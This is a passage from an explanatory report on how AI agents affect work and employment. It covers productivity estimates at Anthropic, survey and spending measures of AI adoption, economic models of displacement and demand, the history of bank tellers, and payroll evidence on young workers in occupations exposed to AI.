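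The result could depend on how easily extra code can replace other research work, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. Kwa varied this elasticity from 0.5 (hard to swap) to 2 (easy to swap), and the estimate barely moved, from 2.75 to 2.91. It was stable only because the code figure of 8 happens to be close to the one value, about 7.4, at which the elasticity hardly matters. Putting 45 into the same model gives 3.7 times at the low end and about 12 times at the high end. The larger code figure is therefore less useful for estimating productivity.

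These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI, which is unlikely. Kwa found that developers in METR's 2025 trial added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Counting lines would have shown a large gain, even though tasks took 19% longer with AI. If Anthropic's new code uses about 1.8 times as many lines for the same work, near the middle of that range, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the researcher's gain drops to around 2 times.

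Some of the code also does things that nobody would have paid a person to do. At METR, Kwa has seen colleagues generate a diagram of every dependency in a project, and redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Other extra code is valuable, but the time it would have taken to write by hand is a poor measure of its value. The State of AI describes how AI at Anthropic, working on its own, shipped over 800 fixes and cut an error rate by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic saved four years of work only if it would otherwise have assigned someone to the job. If not, it gained whatever the lower error rate was worth.

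Kwa's central estimate for the researcher's gain is about 2.5 times, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median staff member reported a larger gain, producing 4 times as much with AI. The following month, the company estimated that AI was still far from doubling its overall pace of progress. Some of that gap is expected, because progress also depends on computing power. By one formula that Kwa cites, researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

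In the autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how its team analysed the benchmarks. The team had spent 11 weeks reviewing the company's internal performance data and interviewing about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A doubling is still a very large change for a research organisation, and it came in the same period as the 45-fold rise in code.

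## Adoption: how much work is handed to agents

Premise 4 of the argument for falling employment is that employers adopt agents. Adoption means the actual use of AI at work, which varies widely. A company can pay for AI tools that its staff ignore. An employee can use a chatbot twice a year to polish a letter, use it every day to draft reports, or give an agent a whole task and only check the result. Only delegating whole tasks removes them from someone's workload, although daily help can also reduce paid hours.

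### From access to delegation

In August 2026, 53% of US employees polled by Gallup said they used AI in their role at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in technology and 29% in finance, but no more than 17% in seven of the ten industries. Use is rising steadily. In February, the three national figures were 50%, 28% and 13%, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (2026).

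Gallup's frequencies don't show how much of a task AI does. In July 2026, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed US adults about ten common office tasks. They asked whether AI now handles all or nearly all of a task that respondents or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. In Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026), 20% said this had happened with at least one of the ten. The shares for individual tasks were much lower, the highest being 7.1% for analysing data and 5.7% for reading work documents.

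The 20% could overstate or understate delegation. The question covers the respondent's team, so five colleagues who stopped sending records to the same contractor could all answer yes. But it leaves out tasks that respondents used to do themselves and now give to an agent. The survey would also exclude the contractor if they were now out of work.

Most people who use AI for a task say it helps with only part of it. Among workers who design software, 57% use AI for that work, but only 10% say it does all or nearly all of it. For each of the other nine tasks, the share who say AI does all or nearly all of the work is below 7%. Premise 4 is therefore true of AI tools in general, but for whole tasks it is true of only a small minority of workers so far.

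### Why the figures differ so much

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% of establishments had used it, and 28.2% expect to within six months, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier.

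Even this survey's results are hard to compare over time. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, so a factory that used it just for advertising copy could answer no. With the broader question, the rate in manufacturing rose by 7.5 points, or 159%, from about 5% to 12%. The Bureau changed the wording again for responses collected from 19 October 2026. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026), an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 25.0% probably comes from the newest wording, which may have confused some respondents.

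Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In the Census survey, 18% of firms used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. In an Atlanta Fed survey of executives, firms that had adopted AI employed 78% of the workforce.

The first reason for the gap is the unit being counted, firms or workers. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they provide only 27% of jobs. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of firms but provide 56% of jobs, and they use AI more. For example, an economy might have 99 firms with ten employees each and one with 1,000. If the large firm and ten small ones use AI, 11% of firms use it, but those firms employ 55% of workers (1,100 of 1,990). If a third of the people in those firms use AI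 themselves, 18% of all workers use it.

Allen thinks such differences explain most of the gap, but they can't explain all of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, weights the Bureau's survey by employment, and the rate rises only from 18% to 32%, still less than half of the executives' 78%. The executives chose from a list of seven technologies that included robotics and machine learning, so they could count systems unrelated to chatbots or agents. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use, and that respondents to the Census survey may think only substantial use counts. About a tenth of the Census respondents said they didn't know.

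Payment records don't depend on what people remember or are willing to admit. Ramp, a company that handles business spending, counts a business as an adopter if it paid for an AI product during the month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) puts the rate at 55.9% in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's measure also misses free tools and AI features built into other software, and doesn't show how much businesses use the products they pay for.

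Listing example tasks in a survey question can also raise reported AI use. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 55% of workers said they had used AI for at least one of 11 named tasks, such as writing or generating ideas. The Bureau's figure for AI use by businesses was below 20% in the same month.

| What counts as adoption | Who is counted | Date | Share |
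|---|---|---|---|
| The employer uses any of seven AI technologies | Workforce, by employer | November 2025 | 78% |
| The business paid for an AI product that month | Ramp's business customers | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| The worker has used AI for at least one of 11 tasks | US workers | March 2026 | 55% |
| The employee uses AI at least a few times a year | US employees | August 2026 | 53% |
| The business used AI in the past two weeks | US establishments | Late 2026 | 25.0% |
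| AI does all or nearly all of a task once given to a coworker or contractor | Employed US adults | July 2026 | 20% |
| The employee uses AI daily | US employees | August 2026 | 16% |

These rates don't measure how many hours of work involve AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but that the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

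### Tokens

Usage records show a much faster change. OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to more than 400 AI models, records whether each response ends with the model calling a tool. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) classify tokens as agentic if they are in a response that ends with a tool call, and they use the number of these tokens over time to study job postings.

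Agentic tokens were 0.3% of OpenRouter's total in January 2025 and 8.5% that September. Then Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, and the share rose every month. It reached 21.5% in December 2025, 53.9% in April 2026 and 76.8% in the first 27 days of September 2026. Non-agentic tokens also grew over the whole period, about fiftyfold, from 2.2 trillion to 112 trillion a month, while agentic tokens went from almost nothing to 371 trillion.

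Token counts greatly overstate how much work has moved to agents, because an agent usually rereads the whole record of its work at each step, while a chatbot that answers one question reads that question once. If an agent takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record, it processes 210,000 tokens to produce a record of 20,000.

In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, agent and coding tasks used 66.5% of the tokens. Agent requests averaged 48,282 tokens and coding requests 61,007, compared with 9,477 for the rest. Dividing each group's share of tokens by its average request size suggests that agent and coding tasks made up only about 26% of requests. Their share of finished jobs is probably smaller still, because an agent can make dozens of requests to complete one job.

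Even a correct count of the jobs done by agents would give their share of AI use, not their share of all paid work. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's tokens. Its agentic tokens grew 12.5-fold between February and August 2026, though a few heavy users could account for much of that growth. Over the same period, the share of US employees who use AI daily rose by only three percentage points. The two sources cover different people, but the contrast suggests that the growth comes more from existing users running agents for longer than from new users.

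### Automating and augmenting

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, examines who does the work in each conversation. A model sorts anonymised conversations into five patterns. Two count as automating, where the person hands over a task with little further discussion or just passes error messages back until the result works. The other three count as augmenting, where the person develops work together with Claude, asks it to explain something, or has it check their own work.

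In the first report, from February 2025, 43% of conversations were automating and 57% augmenting. In November 2025, 45% of conversations on Anthropic's consumer app were automating and 52% augmenting, with the rest unclassified. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, 77% of use was automating in the September 2025 report. Agentic tokens were still below 12% of OpenRouter's total in November 2025, so the split has probably moved towards automating since then.

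The labels describe individual conversations rather than whole jobs. If a bookkeeper asks Claude for a spreadsheet formula and pastes it in, the conversation counts as automation, but the bookkeeper still reconciles the account. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) also argue in *Who Delegates to AI?* that a single prompt takes so little commitment that the same record could come from an idle experiment or from someone who relies on AI every day.

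### Agent instructions on GitHub

Lee and colleagues therefore looked for evidence that takes more effort to produce. Many people who use agents write "skill files", which tell an agent how to do a particular kind of work, and publish them on the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers started with 3.8 million files and kept the 887,568 that were usable, in English, related to work and not duplicates. They converted each file's description and each of 17,951 O\*NET tasks into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar each task was to each file. An occupation's score is the average similarity over its tasks, with more weight on the important ones.

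Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, followed by software testers and management analysts. Technical writers and industrial production managers are also near the top. Oral surgeons (0.041), podiatrists and drywall tapers have the lowest scores. Scores rise with wages in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fall with wages in those that require a master's or more.

These scores show which occupations' tasks people write agent instructions for, which is not quite the same as which occupations delegate work. A programmer may write a file for bookkeeping that no bookkeeper uses. The averaging also hides specialised work. If 1,000 files matched a dermatologist's task perfectly, they would raise that task's score by only about 0.001, because the score also averages in the other 886,000 files. Lee and colleagues treat the index as a sign of what early adopters are doing.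 It correlates weakly (0.26) with observed exposure, which is based on Claude use, and more strongly (0.56) with a measure of what AI could learn to do.

### What slows adoption

Even when agents can do a task and save time on it, employers may still take years to hand it over, partly because agents have to be integrated into existing work. An agent that prepares invoices needs access to the accounts, permission to change them and someone who knows what to do when it stops. In Gallup's August survey, 49% of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that employees see larger gains where AI fits well into existing systems and managers support its use. This is a correlation, and managers may be keener on AI where it already works. Firms also tend to start small. In the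 Census data, 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

Epoch AI's survey gives more direct evidence on checking. Workers used 66% of AI outputs with minor edits at most, but only 6% with no changes. About one in six tasks took longer with AI than before, whether AI did part of the task or nearly all of it. Some of these tasks may have taken longer because workers chose to do them more thoroughly. The figures leave out people who gave up on AI for a task because checking took too long, so the survey may understate the problem.

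The cost per accepted result also includes checking, and it is probably still too high for most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Evidence from companies is indirect. Benaich cites a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, but only 37% credited it with any gain in operating profit. Either high costs or light use could explain this.

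Liability gives a firm a reason to keep a person on the task, but it is the hardest cause to isolate. It could explain the low scores of highly paid, highly educated occupations on GitHub. Lee and colleagues point out that two other explanations fit equally well. The work may be too hard to describe in advance, or professionals may prefer not to write down how they do it.

The last cause is reorganisation, since faster drafts help little if the approval process stays the same. In May 2026, 65% of employees at organisations with AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation works. Lee and colleagues suspect that reorganisation will delay agents less than it delayed earlier technologies, because people can set up an agent in plain language without a purchasing department or a specialist. That is plausible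 for the people in their data, who mostly didn't need permission. An employer who wants to cut staff has more reorganising to do, because the tasks that agents can't take over must be divided among fewer people.

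## Substitution and complementarity: when faster tasks mean fewer jobs

Even if agents save time and employers adopt them widely, the number of jobs depends on what happens to the labour saved. The argument for falling employment assumes, in premise 5, that extra demand and new tasks do not absorb this labour. An agent substitutes for people when it does work that an employer would otherwise pay them to do, and it complements them when it makes their remaining work more valuable. The same agent can do both. One that drafts contracts may substitute for the junior lawyer who used to draft them and complement the partner, who can now take on more clients.

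### Displacement, demand and new tasks

Economists often sort the effects of automation into three forces, following Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. Displacement means that machines take over tasks, so each unit of output needs less labour. The productivity effect means that the product gets cheaper, customers buy more of it, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people.

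A bookkeeping firm could see all three effects. An agent takes over the reconciliations, which cuts the hours per client. The firm lowers its fee, and small businesses that used to keep their own books sign up. Some clients then ask for a monthly cash-flow forecast, which the firm never had time to offer.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) use US industry data to study why employment growth slowed over the previous three decades. They attribute the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. The estimate is indirect because they infer changes in tasks from industry totals, but it suggests that new tasks don't automatically keep pace with the loss of old ones.

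*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that about 60% of Americans at work in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. At a steady rate, that means about 1.2% of employment moved into new kinds of work each year. If agents took over 30% of the labour in an industry within ten years, they would displace about 3.5% a year, roughly three times as fast. New work might also appear faster than it used to, but it would have to speed up a lot to keep pace.

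New work often goes to people other than those who lost their jobs. Autor and Thompson point out that factory workers replaced by machines rarely became programmers. Agents might also learn some of the new tasks soon after people invent them. In chess and Go, teams of a person and a computer briefly beat either one alone, until computers improved and human help no longer made them stronger.

### How much extra demand is enough

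The first two forces can be put into a short calculation. Take a product whose only cost is labour, and set its price, the quantity sold and employment all at 1. Agents then take over 30% of the labour at no cost, and the price falls by the full saving, to 0.7. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. With a constant elasticity, customers buy 0.7^(−ε) units, each of which needs 0.7 units of labour, so

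employment = 0.7 × 0.7^(−ε) = 0.7^(1 − ε)

Agents usually cost something, and if they cost a third of the labour they replace, the price falls only to 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8, and employment becomes 0.7 × 0.8^(−ε).

| Elasticity of demand | Change in employment, free agents | Change in employment, agents at a third of the labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −16% | −22% |
| 1 | 0 | −12.5% |
| 2 | +43% | +9% |

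With free agents, employment holds steady at an elasticity of 1. With agents at a third of the labour cost, the break-even elasticity rises to about 1.6, because each unit needs the same amount of human labour as with free agents but customers get a smaller price cut. If agents cost 90% of the labour they replace, the break-even elasticity is almost 12, which hardly any product could reach. An employer would still save a little by using them, so the worst case for workers is an agent that is only just worth adopting. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) similarly argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation can be good for workers, but only if AI is far better than the people it replaces.

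Some evidence on the cost comes from *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026), a study from Ramp, the business-spending company. It compared firms that had relied heavily on online freelancers before ChatGPT with firms that had relied on them less. By the third quarter of 2025, the heaviest users were spending 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar they cut from freelance spending, and the next group was spending 30 cents more. Those costs would put the break-even elasticity between about 1.04 and 1.5.

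The true cost is probably higher, because Stevens could not observe the pay of staff who set up the AI and check its work, and because the ratio counts the whole fall in freelance spending as replacement by AI. Firms that spent most of their budget on freelancers in early 2022 may have cut back for other reasons, such as finishing a project. The heaviest users' freelance spending was also already unusual in late 2021, before ChatGPT, which makes the comparison less reliable.

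The calculation also makes several assumptions that favour employment:

- Firms pass on the whole saving. If they keep it as profit, the price and the quantity stay the same and employment falls by 30%, whatever the elasticity.
- Labour is the only cost. If it is half the cost, free agents cut the price only to 0.85, and the break-even elasticity rises to about 2.2.
- The elasticity stays constant as the price falls. In practice, customers eventually have enough.

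The 30% is the saving after people have checked the agents' work. The calculation treats wages and quality as fixed and leaves out new tasks, which would help workers. It also leaves out customers' spending of the money they save, which can create jobs elsewhere.

Premise 5 can therefore be true for one product and false for another. A company needs only one set of annual accounts, even if the price halves, whereas cheaper software or video could well attract many new buyers. Without an estimate of the price elasticity of demand for a particular service, we can't tell whether a 30% cut in labour per unit would raise or lower employment.

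### Bottlenecks

The calculation treats tasks as separate, but in many jobs one badly done task can spoil the whole result. A tax return with correct figures is useless if it has the wrong client's name on it. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer called his model of such work the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the idea to AI in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and output is the product of the tasks' qualities. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on each of the others.

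Suppose a job has four tasks, and a worker who spreads the day evenly does each at a quality of 1, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. A machine takes over one task at the same quality. The worker now has a third more time for each of the other three, which raises their quality to 1.33 and output to 1.33³, or about 2.4. Output would rise even if the machine did its task only half as well as the worker did. Because the worker now produces more, the employer may pay more to keep them.

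The firm needs a better machine for each further task it automates. If wages and the machine's price don't matter, it gains from automating the first task once machine quality passes 0.42, the second at 0.59 and the third at 1. It gains from automating the fourth and last only at 4, because a person who spends the whole day on one task does it four times as well as when splitting the day across all four. AI could improve steadily for years while the division of work changed only at those four points. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks separately, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another.

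The example makes the strong assumption that quality rises in proportion to time spent. Spending four times as long on a routine letter does not make it four times as good. If the remaining tasks are already done well enough, the worker has spare time, and the employer can get the same work done with fewer people.

Economists who study growth make a similar argument about whole economies and call the bottlenecks "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as one had in the 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that machines' productivity in a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The tasks that people still do therefore limit growth more and more, and the people who can do them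 become scarce.

This protects workers only if the bottleneck is human labour. The blog Bayesian Investor argues that the bottlenecks after 2030 will mostly be things like energy supply instead. If so, higher earnings would go to the owners of power stations rather than to workers such as bookkeepers.

### The last human task

*Automation, Partial and Full* (Growiec, 2021) gives the general result that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the other steps, while automating every step lowers demand for human work. The table applies the elasticity calculation to a product with an elasticity of 2, starting from employment of 100, and shows how suddenly employment can turn from rising to falling.

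| Share of labour that agents take over | Employment, free agents | Employment, agents at a third of the labour cost |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 143 | 109 |
| 50% | 200 | 113 |
| 80% | 500 | 92 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 63 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The very large numbers are unrealistic, because no product keeps an elasticity of 2 while its price falls by 99%. The shape of the employment curve matters more. If agents are free, employment rises until the last task is automated, then drops to zero. If agents cost something, employment peaks when they do about half the work and then falls. An economist who studied only the effect at 30% automation would find growth in both cases and could not tell what happens at 90% or 100%.

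Employers also have a stronger incentive to automate a job's last remaining task. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. The firm still needs its workers if the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, but it saves the entire wage bill if that task is the only one left. A comment under the essay adds that such jobs could disappear abruptly after years in which their workers became more valuable. If so, rising pay in an occupation is weak evidence that its jobs are safe.

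The fall need not be so sharp if the value of the remaining tasks grows quickly enough. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income collapses near full automation only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks faster than the combined boost from tools that help people and growth in the rest of production. If that share halved every year while pay for each remaining task doubled, total labour income would not change. This can continue as long as some human task remains, however small.

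### Expert and inexpert tasks

Pay depends on more than the number of tasks that agents take over. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine record-keeping in 1980, and computers took over much of it in both jobs. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the US fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, but their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Over the same period, the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

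Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain the difference by the tasks that remained. Software took basic arithmetic and filing away from accounting clerks and left them with problem-solving, which fewer people can do. It took harder work, such as computing prices, away from inventory clerks and left them with counting and stocking, which almost anyone can do. Workers must be able to do every task that remains in their occupation, so removing the easy tasks shrinks the pool of qualified people and raises pay, while removing the hard tasks expands the pool and lowers pay.

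They tested this on 303 US occupations by comparing task descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018, and judged how much expertise a task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18% relative to other occupations, while its employment tended to fall. Routine work was the expert part of an inventory clerk's job but the inexpert part of an accounting clerk's.

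Saturated demand could also explain the fall in the number of accounting clerks, as Autor and Thompson acknowledge, because businesses need only so much bookkeeping. They assume an elasticity of demand above 1, so demand in their model always grows enough to absorb higher productivity. Clerks' rising pay fits their own explanation better, although average pay would also rise if employers let the least skilled clerks go first.

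Agents could do either kind of task. By this reasoning, an insurance adjuster should earn more if agents handle only the routine forms, and a translator should earn less if agents do the translating.

### Entry-level work and training

The same task can be among the most skilled parts of one worker's job and the least skilled parts of another's. When an AI tool does basic programming, a senior software engineer gains time for design, but for a junior engineer that programming is often their main marketable skill. Autor and Thompson therefore expect entry-level pay to fall, though they think employment could rise as people with less technical skill enter the field. The relative decline in employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI suggests that, so far, lower skill requirements have not led employers to hire more of them.

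There are other reasons to expect junior jobs to go first. Managers tend to give beginners short, well-defined tasks, and agents do best on these. Senior colleagues already have to check trainees' work, and could check an agent's instead. Employers can also shrink a junior team without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports that the number of US bank tellers has fallen by nearly 30% since 2010, while job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two-thirds. People looking for a first job would have noticed the change well before working tellers did.

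Hiring fewer junior workers does harm later, because junior work is also training. Suppose that, with agents doing the routine tasks, a trainee costs a law firm $30,000 more over two years than they bring in, and is then worth $50,000 more to the firm than their pay. Training them is worthwhile for the profession as a whole. But if half of all trainees leave for other firms after two years, the firm can expect to gain only $25,000, which is less than the training cost, so it doesn't hire them. If every firm does the same, ten years later there are too few experienced lawyers, including those needed to check the agents' work.

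Autor and Thompson are fairly optimistic that other forms of training will replace the lost entry-level jobs. Medical residencies, apprenticeships and flight simulators already train people before they are fully productive, and they expect similar arrangements to emerge if experts are valuable enough. That may take years, since a shortage of experts becomes obvious only after the missing trainees would have become experts. AI can also teach. The chat assistant for support staff seems to have helped new workers learn faster, but they were still handling the customers themselves. Trainees lose that practice when an agent does the task for them.

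### The bundle argument

A common reassurance is that jobs are bundles of tasks, so jobs will survive even if AI does many of the tasks. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Most jobs contain many different tasks.
2. AI can't do all of them.
3. The tasks that remain are costly to separate from the rest, so the same kind of worker has to do them.
4. There is enough of the remaining work to employ about as many people as before.

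Most office jobs consist of many tasks, but some jobs have very few. Imas notes that about 3 million Americans drive trucks, and that for long-haul drivers most of the work is the driving itself. Reliable self-driving trucks would leave little of the long-haul job, although truck drivers score low on exposure to language models.

Agents can also take over the coordination between tasks, which weakens premise 2. In an example from Gupta and Kumar, a paralegal's job seemed safe because someone had to decide what to research first and when to ask the partner, but an agent given the goal makes those decisions itself. They also imagine agents that close the monthly books at 80% of human quality, with one person catching the errors of fifty agents. The employer would then have little reason to find other work for the bookkeepers.

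One reviewer for fifty agents is hard to believe at present. If each agent does one bookkeeper's work, review can take only 2% of the time the work used to take. If review takes 27% of that time, as in GDPval, one reviewer could cover fewer than four bookkeepers' work. The best agents also failed most of the Remote Labor Index's projects. For most jobs, premise 2 is probably still true, but a ratio of one to four would be enough to change employment.

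Employers often can't separate a job's tasks. Autor and Thompson give the example of expense claims, which professionals file themselves because only the traveller knows why they spent the money. But this can change, because AI tends to take over the steps next to those it already does, as Demirer and colleagues found. An agent that books and pays for the trip also has a record of what the expense was for.

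The argument fails most often at premise 4. Suppose ten lawyers each spend 30% of their time on work that an agent takes over, and no task can leave the bundle. Seven lawyers can now do all the remaining work, each still covering the full range of remaining duties. The occupation survives, but three people lose their jobs. The firm needs about 43% more work to keep all ten (1 / 0.7 ≈ 1.43), so the outcome again depends on the elasticity of demand. The bundle argument gives good reason to doubt that an occupation will vanish soon, but little reason to expect it to stay the same size.

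### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the usual example of a job that survived automation. The number of cash machines in the US quadrupled to about 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, according to a research brief by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2016). Total US employment grew faster, so tellers' share of jobs fell.

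In *Tellers, toil and technology*, the economist James Bessen (2015) explains how cash machines and teller jobs could grow together. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers in an average urban branch from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more dealing with customers, which made them more valuable to the bank.

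By Bessen's figures, the average urban bank branch had 65% as many tellers in 2004 as in 1988, but there were 1.43 times as many branches, so the total number of tellers in urban branches fell by about 7%. Banks opened more branches partly because branches had become cheaper, but also because states were relaxing their limits on opening them, as the economics blog Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes. Some of the extra demand for tellers therefore came from a change in the law.

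US bank branches then began to close, and the country has lost roughly 20,000 since the 2010 peak of more than 90,000, according to the Richmond Fed (2025). Tellers held 339,200 jobs in 2025, nearly 40% fewer than in 2010, though the two counts may not be fully comparable. In *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a further 13% decline by 2035. It cites online banking and mobile cheque deposits, which mean fewer customers visit branches, and newer machines that can do more of tellers' work, such as issuing debit cards.

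Marcellus' *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* quotes the writer David Oks, who argues that the cash machine automated a teller's tasks inside a branch, while the smartphone made the branch unnecessary. Oks points to Bank of America, whose headcount fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018. That figure covers all its staff, and 2010 came soon after a financial crisis that forced banks to cut costs, so phones can't explain the whole drop. His argument about branches still fits the teller figures well. Banks could respond to cheaper branches by opening more of them, but only while customers wanted to visit them.

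AI agents could increase or reduce the work available to office staff. If an accounting firm uses agents for reconciliations, as banks used cash machines for withdrawals, its lower fees may bring in new clients. But a business owner whose own agent keeps the books would not become a client, and the firm's bookkeepers would lose that work even if the firm had automated none of their tasks.

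## Employment effects: comparing more and less exposed occupations

Economists can also test the conclusion directly, without relying on the five premises, by checking whether employment has fallen in the occupations where AI can speed up the most work. They usually sort occupations by exposure score and compare how employment changed in the more and less exposed ones after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

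Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose employment goes from 100 to 103 in exposed occupations and from 100 to 108 in the others. The estimated effect of AI is the difference in growth, −5 percentage points, rather than the 3% gain in exposed occupations alone. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a growing population, cancels out.

The estimate is right only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without AI. Researchers can only check whether they did so before 2022, which makes the assumption more or less believable. It is a strong assumption here because the groups are so different. Anthropic's economists found that the most exposed quarter of US workers earned 47% more than workers with no exposure, and that 17.4% of the most exposed had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed. Higher interest rates or the end of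 the pandemic hiring boom could easily have affected accountants and cooks differently. The method also assumes that AI doesn't affect the comparison group, which is false if people who can't find office work become cooks.

### Payroll records of millions of workers

The best-known comparison is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published it in August 2025 and updated it a year later with data to June 2026. They used payroll records from ADP, a company whose clients employ over 26 million Americans. They kept only firms that appear in every month from January 2021, which left 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. They then ranked occupations by GPT-4's 2023 exposure scores and divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

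Payroll records suit this question because they cover enough people to track workers in their early twenties within a group of occupations each month. They also show whom firms paid, whereas surveys rely on people's answers. But the sample has a larger share of large firms and exposed occupations than the whole economy, and a smaller share of shops and restaurants. About 30% of the records lack a job title, and the researchers filled in many of the missing titles from the same worker's records in other months.

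| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers in the sample | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth of occupations | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Ages 35–49, two most exposed fifths | about +10% |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not displaced workers across the economy. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew only slightly more slowly than in the rest. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same exposed occupations show no comparable gap.

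### What the 19% measures

The 19% is the decline in young workers' employment in exposed occupations relative to the others. Their employment fell to 0.89 of its starting level in exposed occupations and rose to 1.10 in the others, and 0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81. The actual fall in exposed occupations since 2022 was 11%. Growth in the comparison group accounts for 10 of the 21 percentage points between the two groups, or about half.

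That growth distorts the comparison if it includes people who would otherwise have had exposed jobs. A graduate who can't find work as a junior analyst and becomes a restaurant manager counts twice, once as a loss in exposed jobs and once as a gain in less exposed ones. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 young workers in the sample had exposed jobs and 43 had less exposed ones. By June 2026, the figures were about 51 and 47. The table shows how the result changes with the number of entrants diverted this way, assuming AI caused the whole gap.

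| Share of the comparison group's growth that came from diverted entrants | Shortfall in exposed occupations | Jobs missing overall, per 100 young workers in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 12 |
| Half | 15% | 7 |
| All | 11% | 2 |

The shortfall in exposed occupations is large in every row, but the number of young people without any job varies sixfold. Diversion therefore matters most for estimates of unemployment based on the study.

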